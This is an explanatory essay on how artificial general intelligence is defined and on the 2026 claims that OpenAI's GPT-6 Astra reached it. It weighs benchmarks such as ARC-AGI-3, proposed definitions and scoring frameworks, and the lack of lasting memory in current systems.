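# Claims of progress toward AGI and the built-in traits such a system would need

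## What AGI means and what it would be to need a trait

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thinks "we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI "has arrived". The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Other critics hold that today's systems lack traits people are born with, such as the drive and the ability to keep learning.

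Judging that last complaint requires settling what "AGI" means and in what sense such a system might need the missing trait.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. He used it for machines that could run a mine, pilot an aeroplane or plan a battle in place of people. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. Apart from acquiring knowledge, this definition requires little beyond the ability to do the work. Gubrud added that the systems need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any competence that their job does not call for.

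The term spread by a different route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked his friends for a less controversial title, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The existing phrase "strong AI" had the drawback of implying that everyone else's AI was weak. Goertzel thought "general" was not quite right either, because any real system will be better at some kinds of problems than others.

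The book's definition was more demanding than Gubrud's, and it made learning and a kind of self-knowledge part of what "AGI" means. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes the definition. Under it, AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers created it.

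OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify which humans set the standard, whether "most" work includes nursing and plumbing, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may still have. But it is a practical standard, because an economist could in principle check it by looking at whether people or machines do the work. It does not explicitly require the system to learn, remember or want anything.

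Usage has since loosened, both at OpenAI and elsewhere. A later OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI only as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The five-step scale of progress that OpenAI drew up in 2024 runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization, and it does not include the term (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). Brockman acknowledged at the briefing for Astra that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Other people now use the term for an intelligence well above the human level, or for a conscious machine.

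Some critics think this vagueness is deliberate. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the organizations that offer them. That may be so, but people with no financial stake would still disagree. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess one claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those that set staged levels of ability, compare a system with a human mental profile, or measure how efficiently it learns new skills did not. The economic definitions were inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. This shows that people can agree on every test score and still disagree about AGI. Aguilera Briones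 chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't settle whether Astra is AGI.

### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion about what AGI means comes from conflating breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle) with level (how well it handles them). In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (systems that learn from text to produce text), which were general but barely articulate.

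Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. He argues that although engineers train a language model on one narrow task, guessing the next word, doing it well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. A model that does it well can therefore attempt an open-ended range of tasks that its makers never trained it for. In people, language is a separate faculty, and a patient who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

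Whether a system counts as broad depends on how well it must perform. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, "Levels of AGI", that rates breadth and performance separately. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that they defined breadth as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", so measuring breadth requires choosing a performance level. An early language model could make a recognizable attempt at many tasks but could do far fewer as well as a competent adult. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the scale's levels: a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a virtuoso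 but narrow system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scale for dividing breadth only into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five grades ranging from few tasks to many.

Two objections apply to both measurements. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn more from less, without having to read the entire internet first. On that view, the amount of experience behind a skill counts as well as the skill. The second objection concerns what counts as evidence of intelligence. A commentary in *Nature* argued in early 2026 that language models already have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, answers that engineers built these models to show the outward signs of intelligence, so using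 those signs as the test is circular. This objection applies to tests that rely on fluent conversation, but it has much less force where the result can be checked, such as whether a program runs or a proof holds.

### How a current system is made and run

The arguments about missing traits are mostly arguments about what happens to a model after training, so the stages matter.

A model like Astra is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The error is zero when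 *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process on more text. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors for Astra's training run, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

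The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a checking program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The stages build on each other. Brockman, whom R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes, said that a model with better pretraining learns faster from its mistakes in the later stage and needs to make fewer of them.

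After that the company releases the model, and its weights are normally frozen from then on, so nothing a user types changes them. The company may use the data it has gathered to train a later version with a new set of weights.

A frozen model can still respond to whatever is in its context window, the text and other input that it can process at one time. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can often play it for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. Once the rules drop out of the window, the model is the same as it was before it saw them. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and hold that a robust system should also acquire and keep new knowledge over time.

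People almost always use a model through a harness, the software that assembles the contents of the context window, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as running a program or opening a page) and returns the results. A harness can also save notes to a file and put them back into the window later, which gives the whole system an external memory without changing the model's weights. This makes it unclear whether a test should measure the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often keep the inner workings secret and because people will use the whole system. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

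### Capacities, motivations and innate traits

The traits that critics list include both capacities and motivations. A capacity is something a system can do, such as retain a fact for a month. A motivation is what moves it to do one thing rather than another, or to do anything at all. Burnell and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between a system's capabilities and its "propensities", or what it will tend to do. A system could have an excellent capacity to learn but never use it unless a person gave it an assignment.

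"Innate" describes where a trait comes from, and it can apply to both motivations and capacities. An innate trait is present before the individual learns from its own experience. A baby's hunger is an innate motivation, while reading is a capacity that a child acquires. In a machine, innate traits are the ones the designers fix: the layout of the network, the rule for changing its weights, and the choice of what earns reward. What the network takes from its training text is learned, even though it is all in place before the system is released.

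In the charter, "highly autonomous" may mean only that the system can finish a long job without help, which is a capacity, or that it finds its own work to do, which sounds more like a motivation. The word "reward" causes a similar confusion. During training, reward is a number that determines how the weights change, and a released model with frozen weights need not receive any. The fact that engineers trained a model with reward therefore doesn't establish that the model wants something.

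### Three senses of "need"

The sentence "AGI needs lasting memory" can make three quite different claims, and the same goes for curiosity, emotions or inborn knowledge.

The trait may be needed *by definition*, meaning that a definition of AGI includes it, so a system without it does not qualify, however well it performs. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition requires learning new things in this way. The DeepMind scale does too, though less obviously. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts, the tasks of a "general" system include learning new skills. One settles such a claim by reading the definition rather than by running an experiment, and anyone who prefers another definition can reject it.

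A trait may instead be needed *as a cause*, meaning that no system can reach the performance without it. This is a strong empirical claim, because a single system that reached the target without the trait would refute it. The failure of every system so far supports it only weakly, since the next design may succeed. The claim also makes no sense without a specified target, because a trait could be indispensable for running a company for ten years but irrelevant to passing an examination.

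The last sense is need *in practice*. A system without the trait might meet the definition and do well on the tests, yet be costly, unreliable or tiresome to use. This sort of need comes in degrees, and the evidence for it comes from using systems for real work.

One candidate trait is memory that lasts beyond a conversation. Suppose a small firm uses an AI system as its bookkeeper, and the owner tells it that one supplier always prints the wrong tax code on its invoices. A human bookkeeper would need to be told this only once.

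Whether an AGI needs long-term memory by definition depends on the definition. It does if AGI means matching the mental profile of an educated adult. The best-known proposal of that kind counts long-term memory storage among its ten abilities, and Aguilera Briones notes that the systems examined in that proposal were critically deficient in it. OpenAI's charter doesn't require memory, at least not directly, because the system only has to do work such as bookkeeping better than people do.

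It could not do that reliably with no lasting memory, because reasoning cannot be counted on to recover a correction that is in neither the weights nor the context window in April. Something has to carry the information forward, but that could be a file of notes or a window large enough to hold the year's correspondence. "AGI needs a way to keep information" is therefore a much safer claim than "AGI needs weights that go on changing", and people who argue for the second often give evidence only for the first. Burnell and colleagues avoid this mistake in their tests by measuring how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism.

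The owner could retype the correction every morning. The system would then do well in any test that fits inside one session, and the books would be right on the days the owner remembered. How much this kind of weakness matters across real jobs is uncertain. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect a gap in any major mental ability to hurt a system's performance at work, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate this.

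## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived and the tests behind them

### The claims in order

Huang's post in September 2026 was his second claim that year that AGI had arrived. He first made the claim in March, and that time his standard was an AI that could run a billion-dollar business, even if only briefly. This standard is odd because a company's value also depends on luck and timing, and running a company briefly avoids much of what makes the job hard. But an outsider could at least check whether an AI had done it.

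In April, Brockman estimated that the technology was "70 to 80% there", though AGI has no known end point against which to measure a percentage. His remarks that spring to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, give some idea of what he meant by the term. He said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models could go, and that the answer was AGI. He also explained that the technology is "general" because a single underlying system can handle speech, images, prose, science and programming. This explanation covers the range of tasks but doesn't specify how well the system must handle them.

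By September Brockman was talking about AGI in the present tense, but his claims varied. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which predates the launch, he said that "in some ways" OpenAI was "into the AGI era now". He added that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. At the press briefing on 3 September, he discussed which model marked the arrival of AGI and said, "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. Saying that an AGI era has begun is a weaker claim than saying that Astra is AGI, and only his remark that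 he personally thinks "we're there" commits him to the stronger one.

Huang followed on 6 September with a post that read, in full, "AGI has arrived". He gave no standard for the claim, though he had given one in March. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that Astra was trained on Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more are coming, so Huang was praising a customer's work.

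Neither man seems to have withdrawn his claim by early December, but OpenAI's public statements had moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay in the names of Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the company. The essay proposes limits on how far such systems should exceed people, and says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) reports that Altman, at a conference around the same time, predicted that the next generation of models would be like "the smartest thing in the universe". No one in either article returns to the question of whether Astra is AGI.

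### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The most informative independent test of Astra is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed and runs. The player gets no instructions for an unfamiliar game. It has to try actions to find out what they do, work out how objects behave, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win, changing the plan when something unexpected happens. The games draw only on what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls "core knowledge priors", elementary notions such as objects, shapes and counting. People can solve all the games.

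Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who had not been selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. The benchmark measures both whether a system finishes and how its action count compares with the baseline. If the baseline is 40 actions, a program that finishes in 4,000 by trying every possibility has needed a hundred times as much experience of the game as the median finisher. Because the score includes efficiency, 60% does not mean that a system solved 60% of the levels.

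ARC Prize counts actions because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Most benchmarks that consider efficiency look at computing cost, whereas the number of actions shows how much a system had to interact with a new environment before it could cope with it. Counting actions partly addresses Joscha Bach's complaint that an intelligent system should learn more from less. But the count starts only when the game does, so it excludes the text and practice that went into training.

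### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. These are the scores on the "Semi-Private" set of games, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
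|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

A model plays a game through a long series of requests. With the Standard harness, each request supplies all the information needed to solve the game, but the model's earlier reasoning does not carry over. If Astra works out on one turn that a lever lengthens a bridge, it must write that in its visible notes or work it out again later. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

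In the table, Astra's score with the Standard harness rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. (The setting with no reasoning effort beat the low one, which ARC Prize does not explain.) With the Provider Adapter, the setting made almost no difference, and Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard runs seems to have gone into rebuilding what the model had already worked out. Consistent with this, where Astra solved a game under both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster overall and used 49% fewer tokens.

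Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the baseline could remember their reasoning between moves, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they played. With that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but it now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

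Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It recorded each scene in algebraic shorthand, noting where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

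Some of the criticism of the 99.9% score is weaker than it sounds. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use, but ARC Prize presents it as one of its own two harnesses, documents it in an open-source repository and plans to report results from both on its leaderboard. The hidden reasoning that the harness preserves does belong to OpenAI. Live Science also reports that a draft of the launch announcement gave the score as 98.6%, and that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to rerunning tests with small adjustments in search of the best result. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, at the maximum and high settings, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. Picking the best of six results inflates a score, but here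 by little more than a point.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Many human skills have to work where none of this is true, as when a manager must decide what a new department should try to achieve. ARC Prize does regard the result as meaningful progress towards generalization, and it's hard to disagree, because a system that could only repeat patterns from its training would have struggled to beat the median player at games it had to work out from scratch.

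### Scores closer to paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and puzzle games are only indirect evidence that a system can do such work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights scores that leave little or no room for improvement: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests offensive hacking.

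The company's results on tasks that resemble office work, several of which the AGI Society collects, are much lower. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can complete a business process with several steps across multiple applications. These results are more relevant to the charter than the ARC-AGI-3 result is, and they support the claim much less.

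They do not refute it either, because the charter requires a comparison with people and OpenAI's percentages come without a human score on the same tasks. Astra would be far behind experienced office staff if they scored 95% on AutomationBench, but level with them if the tasks were so awkward that they scored 40%. Even a favourable comparison would cover only work done at a screen, which is a large share of the economy but leaves out nursing, building and most repairs.

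Independent testing adds to the doubt. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index, and Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on it, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than models from Anthropic and Meta. Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and it also did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Live Science says that these findings contradict OpenAI's, but both could be right, since a model can improve on one set of tests and not on another. Still, anyone who thinks AGI arrived with Astra in particular has to explain why it scored no higher than the previous model on a broad index.

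Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. On the published evidence, that is a fair criticism of how OpenAI has supported its claim. To meet its charter's standard, OpenAI would have to show that Astra outperforms people across most kinds of paid work, and none of these tests was broad enough to show this.

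### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Because the society considered no empirical test to be generally accepted, it included psychometric tests, game playing, robotics, autonomous driving, scientific discovery, and measures of how long a task a system can complete unaided.

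Much of the evidence was missing or indirect. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The society also notes that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Some older proposed tests would be hard to replace with a benchmark score. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the Robot Student Test, it must enrol at a university and earn a degree, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test, it must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. The results the society lists for Astra come from written problems and software, so they can't show whether it could make coffee in an unfamiliar house or complete several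 years of coursework.

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. Independent mathematicians had not yet examined it. The AGI Society accepts the result as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but points out that an ability shown across several systems is not necessarily one that Astra has.

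A definition based on economic output might allow OpenAI to pool its models' results, since the charter uses the plural "systems" and a customer who needs work done arguably does not care how many models do it. But the claim would then be about OpenAI's models together, not Astra alone. Pooling is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's explanation in April, which described generality as one technology covering many uses.

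### Ten tasks and the goalposts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus did have a test to offer. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up ten tasks as the terms of a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

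- Watch a new film, follow its plot and humour, and summarize it without inventing anything.
- Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about characters and motives that go beyond the literal text.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making up facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
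- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or from conversations with a non-expert.
- Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again on the same condition.

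According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage specified success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Astra's record relates to a few of them. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the task of formalizing mathematics, though that task requires being able to formalize any proof, not just one.

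The research firm Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. It argues that he helped write a definition based on the abilities of an educated adult, then shifted the debate to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. But the requirements date from 2024 and the definition from 2025, so he did not think them up after seeing what Astra could do.

The complaint about difficulty has more substance. Seven of the tasks are within, or nearly within, the reach of many competent professionals, but the other three require prize-winning work. Passing requires eight, so a system that succeeded at all seven would still need one of the three. Almost no human would pass, which is awkward for a test of human-level intelligence. The best reply is that even if success on eight tasks is strong evidence of generality, a system that succeeds on only seven doesn't necessarily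 lack it. Marcus can fairly say that Astra has not met his test, but that doesn't prove Astra falls short of AGI.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, uses yet another standard. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right that such things exist, but they would count against the claim only if AGI means matching every human ability, which is more than OpenAI's charter requires.

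The people claiming that AGI has arrived have also changed their standards. Huang had a standard in March and none in September, and Brockman went from "70 to 80%" to "there" without naming a test for the remainder. It is fairer to judge both sides by whether they set a standard before they knew the result. ARC Prize does well by this measure. It has replaced its benchmark twice as models improved, but it had said in advance that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle the question. Aguilera Briones credits it with revising its first benchmark openly, but notes that scores on the old and new versions cannot be compared directly.

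### Brockman's statement under a formal framework

Aguilera Briones published a framework for judging disputes of this kind in June 2026. It grades a definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five questions:

- Does the definition supply a test that a system could fail?
- Does it require breadth across different domains, without letting the claimant choose the tasks afterwards?
- Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
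- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Will the rule mean the same thing next year?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule. The framework gives no total score because a single number would hide the disagreements it is meant to expose.

Aguilera Briones grades only definitions precise enough to identify what they measure, and sets aside uses of the term AGI with no measurable content. Applied strictly, these rules would exclude Brockman's statement. If it were graded anyway, it would score low on every question. It doesn't specify what would count as failure for Astra, a range of tasks, a comparison group, or how much the system must do on its own. Brockman also allowed that the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next, so he could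 choose the threshold after the event.

A more generous reading is that he meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. Aguilera Briones grades that definition as partial on all five questions. Under it, the claim is testable in principle, but the verdict is still inconclusive because neither a benchmark score nor a demonstration shows that AI is broadly replacing human labour.

The result is more favourable under ARC Prize's definition, which the framework grades high on three questions and partial on the other two. In the original analysis, approaches based on efficient learning did not support the claim that AGI had arrived, partly because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved only 24% of the private problems in an earlier version of the benchmark. Astra's performance has superseded that evidence, so low scores on ARC's puzzles no longer count against the claim. The remaining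 objection is ARC Prize's own caution that its games cover too little of what people can learn.

Brockman set the standard, applied it to his own company's model and announced the result. ARC Prize independently checked one score, but nobody outside OpenAI certified his broader claim about AGI. Aguilera Briones recounts that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft at first reportedly let OpenAI determine when it had reached AGI, and that in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. The public documents do not make clear whether the panel still has a role. In September, Brockman told reporters that the AGI era had begun, but he did not make a formal declaration.

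No independent group has tested whether different people using the framework would give the same grades. This matters less for Brockman's statement, because a claim with no definition would do badly however people graded it.

### What none of the tests measured

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing the traits that critics say are missing. Astra learned how each game worked while playing it, but it did so through its reasoning and notes. The test did not require Astra's weights to change, or any evidence that playing one game had made it better at the next.

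The gap between the two harnesses shows that memory affected the results, but only memory within a single game. ARC Prize did not retest Astra on a game a month later, and the other published scores do not show whether it could remember a customer's correction from one job to the next.

Exploration is one of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test, but the benchmark doesn't show whether a system is curious. Astra explored because it could not otherwise solve the game and a harness prompted it for its next action. This shows that it can explore when a task requires it. Testing whether a system has any motivation to explore would require leaving it with no task and observing what it does. The benchmarks also supply the broader purpose, even when the system has to infer the immediate goal, so they can't show whether it has needs or values of its own.

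The score also does not show where Astra's knowledge came from. The games require some understanding of objects and space, and Astra evidently has enough to play them. Its score would be the same whether that understanding came from the network's design or from the text and images in its training.

OpenAI's latest proposal for measuring progress would not fill these gaps. The December essay favours perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, as a basis for capability thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is derived from the prediction error used in pretraining. One averages −log *p* over a body of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each correct token, and raises *e* to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens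 each time, and a better predictor would have a lower figure. One can calculate perplexity for a model that never updates its weights, retains nothing afterwards and does nothing until someone gives it text.

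## Scoring a system against a list of human abilities

Another way to test a claim of AGI is to check a system against a list of human mental abilities. The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Gary Marcus is a co-author, and Forrester accused him of moving away from this definition. The paper counts a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and it expresses progress towards that standard as a percentage. The scores in October 2025 were 27% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, released in 2025.

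### From human test scores to an AGI score

The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some groups of tests are especially closely correlated. Researchers use a statistical method, factor analysis, to infer a smaller number of abilities that could explain these correlations. CHC arranges the abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent.

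Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from CHC and assigned each 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability into narrower ones. The 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consist of 4 for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
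|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
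| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage, or react to a signal, quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The paper describes tasks and gives sample items, but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of a fixed set makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions in case a model has memorized them. But two graders may give the same system different scores.

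The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area they test. Few graduates are that good at all three of calculus, art history and spotting a wrong note. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

### The zero for long-term memory

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Graders award 4 points for linking previously unrelated things, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. One sample task is to format a balance sheet to a new standard that came up earlier in the week. This is much like remembering the supplier's tax code in the bookkeeping example. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts.

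Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a system with "amnesia" has to relearn the context in every interaction. They regard a very large context window as a "capability contortion", a strength used to compensate for a weakness. It can hold an entire codebase, but using it takes a lot of computation, and they don't expect it to be enough for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They make a similar objection to searching a database. Yet a system with well-organized notes could correctly name the person from yesterday, so whether it should get the marks depends on whether the grader is testing the model alone or the whole system.

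GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI. It lost 10 points for storage, 7 for speed, 6 each for working memory, retrieval and vision, 4 for hearing, 3 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge. Full marks for storage would have raised its score only to 67%.

No later model seems to have a published score on all ten abilities, and some of the 2025 scores are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, where the sample task is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from feedback. Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so it might well do better. But until it is tested, its total could be anywhere from a little above GPT-5's to close to 100%.

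### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Adding up the points is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system could score 90% with no lasting memory. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total.

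A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten percentages, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table shows how GPT-5's score under each rule changes with its mark for storage.

| GPT-5's 2025 scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with 0% for storage | 57% | 0% |
| With 1% for storage | 57% | 39% |
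| With 30% for storage | 60% | 54% |
| With 100% for storage | 67% | 61% |
| With storage and retrieval merged into one ability | 61% | 54% |

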